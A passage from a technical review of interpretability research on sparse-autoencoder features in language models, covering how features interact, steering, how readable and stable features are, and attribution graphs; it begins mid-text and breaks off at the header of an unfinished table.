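Single effects usually explained less of the variation in earlier layers, partly because more computation remained after the intervention. In layer 8 of Llama, they left 20% unexplained for copying, 28% for recalling facts and 32% for comparing numbers. The rotated patterns generally showed the same trend. Llama's copying was an exception, with the unexplained share rising to 26% by layer 27.

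The size of the intervention also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. We would expect this from a smooth function, which is close to a straight line over short distances.

SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately do not necessarily have features whose effects add up better. In a comparison of six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction for an effect. The residual was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43.

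The main test covers only 16 features at one position in one layer. Residuals grew as Ma and colleagues included more features. When Gemma-3 1B compared numbers, the residual rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20. Explaining a whole answer involves far more features and possible interactions, and errors can compound across layers.

### Steering across layers

The effects of single features predicted much less when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B. They took 16 features from earlier work on improving the model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Each feature belonged to a different layer and had a fixed steering strength. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions with 1,024 combinations of these features. When they predicted the ranking of the combinations from single-feature effects alone, the correlation with the measured ranking was 0.587,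 and 64% of the variation in accuracy was unexplained. Including the effects of pairs raised the correlation to 0.779 and reduced the unexplained share to 39%.

This result is not directly comparable with the main test. A feature added at layer 12 can change the activations that later features modify, whereas the features in the main test were all in one layer. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than a difference in scores, because an answer counts as changed only when a different option scores highest.

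The benefit of including pairs also varied between the 14 subjects, each of which had 100 questions. Including pairs raised the correlation for chemistry from 0.32 to 0.71, but made the ranking worse in four subjects, including law, where the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42. A model with pairs must fit 137 numbers instead of 17, and in those four subjects it may have fitted patterns that did not hold for other combinations. Pairwise measurements can therefore improve predictions about steering, but they need testing on new combinations.

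### When three features break a recipe

Some joint effects are visible in the text a model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B, labeled as concerning the philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. The features' directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24. Suppressing any one feature at a moderate strength left the model able to do ordinary tasks, such as writing a soup recipe. Suppressing all three at that strength sometimes made it keep the format of a recipe but fill it with meaningless codes.

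Three features together also change the activation more than one does. To separate the effect of this larger change from that of the particular combination, the researchers tried a single feature and random directions at double strength, which changed the activation about as much as the three features did. They also tried five other sets of three features.

| What the researchers suppressed | Strength of each | Outputs with placeholder codes |
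|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| One of 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| One of five other sets of three features | 500 | 0 of 360 |

The size of the push cannot explain the difference from random directions. The comparison with the single feature is less certain because the numbers are small. The other sets of three also damaged the text, often by making it repetitive, so only the kind of damage was specific to the original three.

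In Gemma-2-2B, the clearest effect came from strengthening three features at once, which broke 58% of the answers to ordinary tasks. Strengthening one feature at the same strength broke none, and random pushes of the same total size broke 1.7%.

Nothing in the three Qwen labels suggests a connection with soup. But the experiment suppressed each feature by subtracting its direction at every token, whether or not the feature was active. The combined change was about 60% as long as a typical activation. So the experiment shows how the model responds to an unusual activation, which may differ from what the features do together on normal text.

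Other tests also need to match total strength when comparing features alone and together. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened the three Qwen features together, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 89% of answers to ordinary tasks. Strengthening the philosophy feature alone by the same amount produced none, but doubling that amount produced it in 56% of answers. Much of the apparent joint effect therefore came from the greater total strength. Both interventions that produced the vocabulary also made the text highly repetitive, but the usual automatic checks for broken output flagged almost none of it.

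### Removing two French features

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for features that were much more active in one language than in nine others. They then removed the directions of the two features most specific to French from Gemma 2 2B. In some layers, removing both harmed the model's predictions of French text by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

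The effects were roughly additive on Spanish and Japanese text. The Japanese result is weak evidence of additivity, because neither feature had much effect there and the sum of two tiny effects is also tiny. Deng and colleagues conclude that the features for any language reinforce one another, but in their French example they did so only in some layers.

### Steering vectors that cancel

Researchers often make steering vectors without a dictionary, by averaging the activations for texts with a trait, such as a formal tone, and subtracting the average for texts without it. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied up to four of these vectors at once. Under all four methods of combining the vectors, adding more made the traits weaker or the text less coherent.

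Some of these failures arise before any nonlinear computation. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone at one layer. If both vectors have length 1, their sum pushes towards conciseness with a strength of only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones have a cosine of 0.46, so if they are also of length 1, their sum pushes towards each tone with a strength of 1.46. Vectors also differ in length, and a long one can dominate the sum.

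Nearly perpendicular vectors don't cancel when researchers add them, but their effects on the output may not add up. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that two approximately perpendicular vectors, such as one for a language and one for conciseness, can work together when each enters the model at the layer where it works best. Using different layers was not enough for Subbiah and colleagues, who also tried it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's features were nearly perpendicular, yet suppressing them together had effects that suppressing any one of them did not.

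### Components that compensate for one another

Effects can also fail to add up because one component makes up for the loss of another. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in GPT-2 Small, using attention heads rather than SAE features. When a sentence mentions only John and Mary, and John gives a drink to someone, three heads help the model choose "Mary". The model scores "Mary" 2.57 points higher than "John". Removing the three heads changed this gap by only 0.28 points, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

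Testing each head in the intact model would miss the backups. Gong and colleagues proved that a backup that does nothing until another component fails can look exactly like an irrelevant component in such tests. They measured each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by how much their effects grew. This ranking scored 0.941 at separating the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

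Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, this judgement depends heavily on one or two core neurons. The researchers gradually moved the values of these neurons towards those for the opposite statement, instead of deleting the neurons. Of 81 other components that the change could affect, 68 responded reliably, and their contributions to the answer changed almost linearly. Most were counterweights, which oppose the core neurons in the normal model and oppose them less as the core neurons' signal weakens.

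Under this account, compensation can make effects non-additive even if every step is linear. Suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight that takes the core's output as input subtracts 2, for a total of 1. Removing the core also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by 1. Removing only the counterweight raises the score by 2. These two effects add up to a rise of 1, but removing both lowers the score by 1. Someone who knew how the counterweight depends on the core would have predicted this.

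Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task that Gong and colleagues used. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. This would make compensation more predictable than the word "backup" suggests, at least for values that occur naturally, since the lines flattened out beyond that range. In models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both changed the other components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one separately, because either neuron can carry part of the signal when the other is weakened.

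### Adding products of features to the decoder

The studies so far take an ordinary dictionary and measure interactions in the model's later layers. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) instead puts interactions into the dictionary itself. Its motivating example is the word "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can have a separate feature for the company, which hides any connection with "star" and "coffee". Or it can add a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature, but that sum would also describe a text that mentions both stars and coffee.

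PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder, but its decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features. Leaving out the triples, the reconstruction is

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ

where the first two terms are the same as in an ordinary SAE, bᵢⱼ is an extra direction for the pair and λ₂ is a learned number. If "star" has strength 2 and "coffee" has strength 3, their product is 6, and the decoder adds 6λ₂ times the extra direction. If either feature is off, the product is 0 and the term disappears. The extra direction can therefore represent something that is in neither feature, such as a brand.

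A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own learned direction. PolySAE gives each feature i a short list of numbers, uᵢ, which can have as few as 64 entries. For a pair, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and converts the result into a direction with a shared matrix C:

bᵢⱼ = C(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ)

In GPT-2 Small, all the interaction terms together add only about 3% to the number of parameters.

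Across 12 comparisons in four models, SAEs with product terms had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary SAEs, with slightly higher error in seven cases. Their single features were better at identifying categories such as the topic of a news story or the language of a text, scoring about 8% higher on average. Product terms may let the basic features stay more focused, but the similar errors are not evidence that describing activations requires products.

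Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether the interactions merely reflect which features often fire together. They calculated the strength of each interaction from the decoder's weights and compared it with how often the pair was active at the same token, and found a correlation of only 0.06. For ordinary SAEs, the correlation between the covariance of two features' activations and how often they occurred together was 0.82. Part of this gap is expected, because covariance is calculated directly from the activations and interaction strength is not. But the low correlation rules out the simplest explanation, that PolySAE gives the strongest interactions to the pairs that most often fire together.

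A steering test in GPT-2 Small gave indirect support. For each of 27 concepts that combine two features, the researchers added both features' ordinary directions to the residual stream and checked how highly the model ranked the intended word. PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27. When they added the directions for Canada and oil, for example, the model completed a sentence about a cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". The test left out the product term, so it shows that PolySAE learned useful basic features, but not that the products steer the model.

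Most of the strong interactions also had no clear meaning in an automatic test. Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score how well 70,000 of them matched the concept that the two features suggest together. About 12% (8,550) scored above 0.9 out of 1.

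## How many features have a meaning people recognise

Researchers disagree about whether single features are much more likely to have a clear meaning than PolySAE's interactions are. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical feature in their dictionaries was interpretable. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checked a sample of features from a newer dictionary and found both a clear pattern and an accurate label for only 11.5% of them.

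The two results come from very different models, one with a single layer and one with 27 billion parameters. The results also rest on different definitions of meaning. Under a strict definition, a feature has a meaning only if a person can understand a description of it and that description predicts when the feature fires. Researchers have tested these requirements in several ways, and the share of features that pass ranges from about a tenth to more than four fifths.

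### Reading the strongest examples

Meng and colleagues needed reliable feature labels to train a language model to describe features from their decoder directions, so they first checked the labels on Neuronpedia. They took 200 random features from a dictionary of about 262,000 for a middle layer of Gemma 3 27B and read the texts that activate each one most strongly. For 155 features (77.5%), the texts had too little in common to reveal a pattern. Of the other 45 features, 23 had an accurate label and 22 did not.

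The 11.5% figure therefore combines two problems. About half of the coherent features had bad labels, which a better labelling method could fix. The other problem is that only 22.5% of features had a pattern a person could see, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

The choice of layer may have lowered this share. Meng and colleagues later used a language model to filter the labels from 12 dictionaries, four for each of three Gemma 3 models. A label passed if the language model rated both the consistency of the examples and the precision of the label at least 4 out of 5, and if the label fitted at least seven of eight examples. The sizes of the resulting training sets imply that 5% to 10% of features passed in the layer the group had checked by hand. At least 19% passed in a layer about a quarter of the way through the same model. In all three models, the layer nearest the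 middle had the fewest passes.

The Gemma 3 dictionaries use the Matryoshka design, which trains the first part of a dictionary to rebuild activations without the rest. Features near the start of the dictionary passed the filter more often, so a person who browses such a dictionary from the beginning will see an unusually readable sample.

Hand checks also depend on the reader's judgement, and here the readers were the researchers themselves. Crowdsourced ratings from outside raters are noisy and usually cover only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, according to *Beyond Top Activations*.

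### Scoring labels automatically

A language model can check far more features than a person can. In the detection test from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a model reads a feature's label and predicts which passages activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applied this test to dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small open model. They tested each feature on 100 passages that activate it and 100 that don't, so guessing would score about 0.5 out of 1. The average score was 0.72.

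The typical label therefore contains real information but leads to many wrong predictions. Even a label that scores well may not identify what activates the feature. Suppose a feature fires only on abbreviated country names in court citations, and its label is "legal documents". If the passages where it doesn't fire come from all kinds of text, few will be legal documents, so the label will score well. A low score is also ambiguous, because it could come from a bad label, a weak scoring model or a feature with no pattern.

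### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features without using labels. They looked at five short passages at a time, four that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and tried to pick the intruder. They saw the active tokens highlighted in the four passages and random tokens highlighted in the intruder. Across 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, an even smaller model, the human answers were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

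If people either recognise the pattern or guess at random, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly, a score of 65% means they recognise it in about 56% of trials (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.65). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features closely followed the human scores (rank correlation 0.85) but were mostly lower, so tests that rely on language models may underestimate how readable features are.

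The human judges were again the researchers, and 56 features is a small sample. The highlighting may also have made the task easier, since random words can look arbitrary next to words that all activate the same feature.

### Looking for related tokens

Liu and Deng tested whether each feature promotes a coherent group of tokens, without using sample texts or labels. They measured how similar the spellings of the feature's ten most promoted tokens are and how close their embeddings are. They also measured how concentrated the feature's effect is on a few of its top 100 tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed all three measures in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

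These percentages depend on the cut-offs chosen for the three measures. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features necessarily pass each measure. The share of the layer's features passing all three would be 12.5% if the measures were unrelated and 50% if they always agreed.

The comparison between layers is more dependable, because the pattern barely changed when Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and rises to more than 50% in the last layer. By contrast, Llama's rate for tokens that switch a feature on starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than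 1% of features pass on either side.

Those features may still have a meaning, because a feature can represent a topic or a relationship without favouring particular tokens. But the filter Meng and colleagues used, which relied on texts, also passed the fewest features in middle layers. The middle layers of the Gemma models therefore seem the hardest to read on two very different tests.

For the tests that use texts, the share also depends on how well a feature has to do:

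| Test | Model | Requirement | Features that pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the strongest examples | Gemma 3 27B | Coherent pattern | 22.5% | Meng and colleagues |
| Reading the strongest examples | Gemma 3 27B | Coherent pattern and accurate label | 11.5% | Meng and colleagues |
| Detection | Pythia-160M | Score of at least 0.62 | 75% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Detection | Pythia-160M | Score above 0.8 | 25% | Paulo and Belrose |
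| Odd one out | SmolLM2 135M | At least 30% right | about 86% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Odd one out | SmolLM2 135M | More than 80% right | about 33% | Paulo and Belrose |

### Weak activations and dead features

Most labels describe only a feature's strongest activations. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000. Over ten million tokens it fires 10,000 times, so the 20 passages where it fires most strongly cover only 0.2% of its activations.

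To include weaker activations, Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into tenths by strength and took the four activating passages in each trial from the same tenth. In the strongest tenth, people answered correctly 78% of the time. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations, though still well above chance. For the most readable features, it stayed above 75% even on the weakest activations.

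They then tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth. If a feature had the same meaning at every strength, this passage would be impossible to find. Yet Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. For many features, the weakest activations must therefore look different from the strongest. With one strong example among weak ones, the model was right only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps the strong example shows the pattern most clearly and so seems least out of place.

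Tests that use texts also leave out dead features, which never fire. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, so if 70% of the live ones had a recognisable meaning, those would be only 24.5% of all its features (0.7 × 0.35). Bricken and colleagues reduced the number of dead features by resetting them during training, so that they could represent activations their dictionary was reconstructing poorly.

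Even when dead features are counted, the share of features with a recognisable meaning is a share of the dictionary, not of what the model represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the size of the dictionary, while the number of concepts in the model is unknown. If a larger dictionary adds mostly features that people can't interpret, the share with a recognisable meaning falls even though the model hasn't changed.

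### Labels for a network with random weights

Some features may have no meaning because they are artefacts of the method. Researchers can check for this by applying the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. The same language model then read passages with highlighted tokens and judged from the label whether the right tokens were highlighted.

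For the largest model, the scores with random weights overlapped with the scores with trained weights. The gap was wider for the smaller models. In a control experiment that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores dropped almost to chance.

A possible explanation is that a random network still starts from the same numbers each time it receives the same token, so an SAE can find a feature for the token "river" even if the network has learned nothing about rivers. Features from the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, which Heap and colleagues see as a sign that they are more abstract.

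A high average label score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. But the experiment does not imply that the features of trained models are artefacts. It gives researchers a baseline to compare those features against. Features that respond to something more general than a single token are most likely to exceed it.

### Features that change with the random seed

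A feature that appears in one dictionary but not in another made in the same way could also be an artefact. An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs for Pythia-160M on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was 30%. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

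*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on a middle layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The paper compared only decoder directions, which makes a match easier. Its dictionaries were also smaller, with 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

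A feature that doesn't reappear in another training run can still have a clear meaning. One feature in the Pythia study fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. One training run can therefore miss features that people could interpret.

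On average, though, features that reappear in other dictionaries are easier to understand. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it appeared in no more than 5%. The stable group contained 4.5 times as many features with a perfect label score as the unstable group. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of the labels for stable ones, so many unstable features seem to respond to fragments of words. A label that describes a word fragment can still predict when a feature fires, even if few people would call the fragment a concept.

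Unstable features also affect the model less. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

These features may still reflect something real. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the group found that together they covered much the same region of activation space in each dictionary. Suppose such a region has four dimensions. One dictionary could describe it with four perpendicular axes, and another with four perpendicular diagonals. Both would cover the whole region, but each axis would have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each diagonal, so no feature would count as a match. In a case like this, the region is a property of the model,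 but its division into features depends on the dictionary's training run, so a label for one feature would describe an arbitrary direction within the region.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a correct way to divide activations and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from one fixed list. They prove that if the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, no other list is as efficient. Any smaller list that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

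In the paper's example, a small dictionary has a single entry for "tree by a sidewalk". Describing a tree on its own then requires a second entry that cancels the sidewalk. This dictionary has as many entries as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but its description of a lone tree is longer. Separate entries are better unless trees and sidewalks nearly always occur together.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

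pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the total frequency of all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant independent of m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer atoms also pass the test. But the guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is proportional to the inverse square of its rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms.

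In experiments, the group found more stability than the proof guarantees. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in all five larger SAEs. When the group trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, the figure was at most 15%.

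The theory also offers an explanation for feature splitting. A feature for words that begin with "a" became less accurate as the dictionaries grew, but recovered in the largest ones. When the group let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, accuracy no longer dipped. Splitting may therefore result partly from allowing too few features to be active at once.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) reported much less agreement in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, published the same month. They trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the Pythia study's strict rule, which requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match.

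| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE | Shared features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on less data rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference, and their labels often scored about as well. For one ReLU dictionary, the average label score was 0.703 with 5 million training tokens and 0.712 with 500 million. Two dictionaries can therefore look equally good on the usual measures while containing different features. One partial match paired a feature for cancer, disease and research with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

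The two papers conflict less than their headline figures seem to. Peng and colleagues began with the features of a small dictionary, which tend to be the most common ones. About 3,000 of its 4,096 features survived in all the larger dictionaries, but these make up only about 2% of the 131,072 features in the largest. The rest could be as unstable as the features Ghosh and colleagues studied. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size trained on different texts, they got 26% to 59%, much closer to the figures in the table, even though they used a looser rule. They also tested only embedding models, so it is unclear whether the 70% figure holds for the activations of a model that generates text.

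Both sets of results are consistent with a dictionary that has a stable core of common features and a long tail of rarer ones that depend on how researchers trained the dictionary. The core features may not be atoms, because common features could also persist for other reasons. A feature can also reappear in every dictionary without anyone knowing what it represents.

### Features that do internal work

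Some features may seem meaningless because they help the model compute instead of representing a subject. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies dense features, which it defines as features active on more than 10% of tokens. These are hard to label from the texts in which they are active, because those texts can be about almost anything.

To check whether dense features are a by-product of training, the group removed their directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so dense features reflect something in the model itself. Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because a feature's strength cannot be negative and an SAE therefore needs two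 features to represent both directions along a line.

The group could explain what several kinds of dense features do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which helps predict a full stop, for example. Others promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. This pattern is obvious from the list of affected tokens but would be hard to see from the texts on which the feature fires.

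Another pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. These features lie largely in directions that have almost no direct effect on token scores. But the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the scores, so adding to these directions shrinks everything else. Suppose the part of the stream that affects the scores has length 3 and the idle part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the part that affects the scores has length 0.6. Without the idle part, it would have length 1. If the better of two candidate tokens would lead by 2 points without the idle part, with a probability of 88%, the idle part reduces its lead to 1.2 points and its probability to 77%.

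The experiments support this explanation. Removing the features made the model's predictions less uncertain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling factor fixed. Some other features in the same directions had little effect on uncertainty, and their role remains unclear.

Dense features are too few to account for most of the unreadable features in a dictionary. The group's figures for one late layer imply that they make up less than 1% of the dictionary, though they are a larger share of the features active on any one token because each fires so often. Features that direct attention also do internal work, and are probably more common than dense features. Liu and Deng found them at every depth of the three models they tested, although such a feature may also promote a coherent group of tokens.

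### Rare features and specialist knowledge

Other features may have a meaning that the person or model reading the examples misses. In the largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues trained, one feature fires on texts about electrical transformers and on the question "why crgo core is used?" A reader who doesn't know that CRGO is a type of steel used in transformer cores may think the question is an exception to the pattern.

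The meaning of a rare feature is harder to recognise because readers have fewer examples to work from. One remedy is to start from a category that experts have already defined and search for a feature that matches it. Peng and colleagues did this with biological species, places and the first letters of words. On average, the best matches came from their two largest dictionary sizes, for both broad and narrow categories. Without the list of species, a person might have seen only unfamiliar names in the texts that activate some of these features.

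This approach can show that a particular feature has a meaning, but not how many features do. Meng and colleagues point out that it finds only what researchers think to look for. It is therefore plausible that some labels fail because recognising the feature's meaning takes specialist knowledge, but none of these studies measures how many fail for that reason.

### Patterns without a word

A person may also recognise a pattern without being able to name it. For this reason, Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can learn from examples to tell when it fires, even if no short phrase can express its meaning. Tests based on labels necessarily miss such features. *AutoPsych*, a proposal for automating experiments on human perception, similarly criticises tests that use language models as limited to concepts that people can put into text.

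Some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied have no fixed subject. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, some pairs of opposite features divide a text into long stretches. In one text, one member of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

The group strengthened one member of a pair at a time and asked a language model which member's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Each pair may therefore track which topic is current, whatever the topics are. The group could not rule out that the pairs represent something general that people don't recognise.

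Claims that a feature has a meaning no word describes are hard to test, because people would also fail to find a word if the feature had no pattern. The best candidates would be features where people do well in the odd-one-out test but every proposed label predicts badly.

### What share the evidence supports

In the three tests that use texts, 11.5%, 25% and about 33% of features met the test's strictest requirement. Each figure comes from a different model and a different kind of dictionary, so they are not directly comparable and don't support a single percentage for all features. But in all three cases, features with a clear and dependable meaning seem to be a minority of the live features, and a smaller minority if dead features are counted too.

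The evidence does not show that most features have no human meaning at all. The best support for that claim is a sample from Gemma 3 27B in which 77.5% of features had no visible pattern, but the sample covers only the strongest activations in one layer, probably an unfavourable one. In SmolLM2, about six in seven features were at least somewhat recognisable. Features that fail a test may also serve a function inside the model or require knowledge that the reader lacks, and researchers have not yet measured how many of the failures are artefacts.

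The share of readable features in a dictionary is also a poor guide to how much of a particular answer people can understand. Stable features tend to be more readable than unstable ones, to fire more often and to affect the predictions more. The features that matter on a given prompt could therefore include a higher share of readable ones than the whole dictionary does.

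## What a graph of features explains about one answer

An attribution graph includes only the features active on one prompt, so it has far fewer interactions to cover than a description of the whole model. Its explanation applies only to that prompt, and even there it leaves out some influences. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the cross-layer version of the method in 2025. Neuronpedia lists several groups that have since built their own tools for it, including tools for the open models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

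### How researchers build a graph

Researchers first replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. With even the best transcoder for the 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild at each layer and token, and they keep attention and the rescaling factors frozen, as the edge calculations require. The corrected replacement then has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt.

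Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. If an MLP writes 10 along some direction and the features rebuild only 8, the error node supplies the other 2. It has edges to later features, because the 2 affects them, but no incoming edges, because nothing in the dictionary explains where the 2 came from. The other nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the likely output tokens.

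The researchers prune the graph to make it readable. They rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. Among the edges, they keep those that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

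### How the model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", a single token. The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised its acronym.

The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word are active where the word appears. Attention carries their contributions to the end of the prompt, where they activate features for writing a particular letter in a particular position, such as an A in second place. Some of these features combine into features for "DA", which help activate a feature that promotes "DAG". Attention also carries a contribution from each word to the output more directly, without any feature in between. Other features, for being inside an acronym and for an acronym that starts with N, also promote the answer.

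"National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it matters mainly by changing where attention goes, which the graph does not cover.

To test these paths, the researchers inhibited each group of features by setting it to the negative of its original strength. Inhibiting the features for a word weakened the letter features that depend on it. The "DA" features weakened when the researchers inhibited either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicted. But inhibiting the "DA" features had a minor effect on the answer, and so did inhibiting the one feature for an A in second place. That feature had a clear effect only when they inhibited it five times as strongly.

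Part of this agreement is almost automatic, because with attention frozen, a direct edge measures how much one feature adds to another's input. Inhibiting the first feature will therefore almost certainly weaken the second. A stronger test is whether the effect carries through to later steps. If "Analytics" supports a letter feature and that feature supports "DAG", inhibiting "Analytics" should also make "DAG" less likely.

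### How much of the computation a graph covers

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. Its reconstruction error is about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder. Two scores measure how much these errors matter in a graph. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt.

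Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One more step of the same kind would lower the replacement score to 0.51.

In a representative graph made with the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so the other 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of this difference, because an error node can contribute at each extra step. On another prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

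Pruning lowers coverage further, because the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt about the acronym of an "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues compared four settings:

| Share of influence kept in pruning | Nodes | Completeness |
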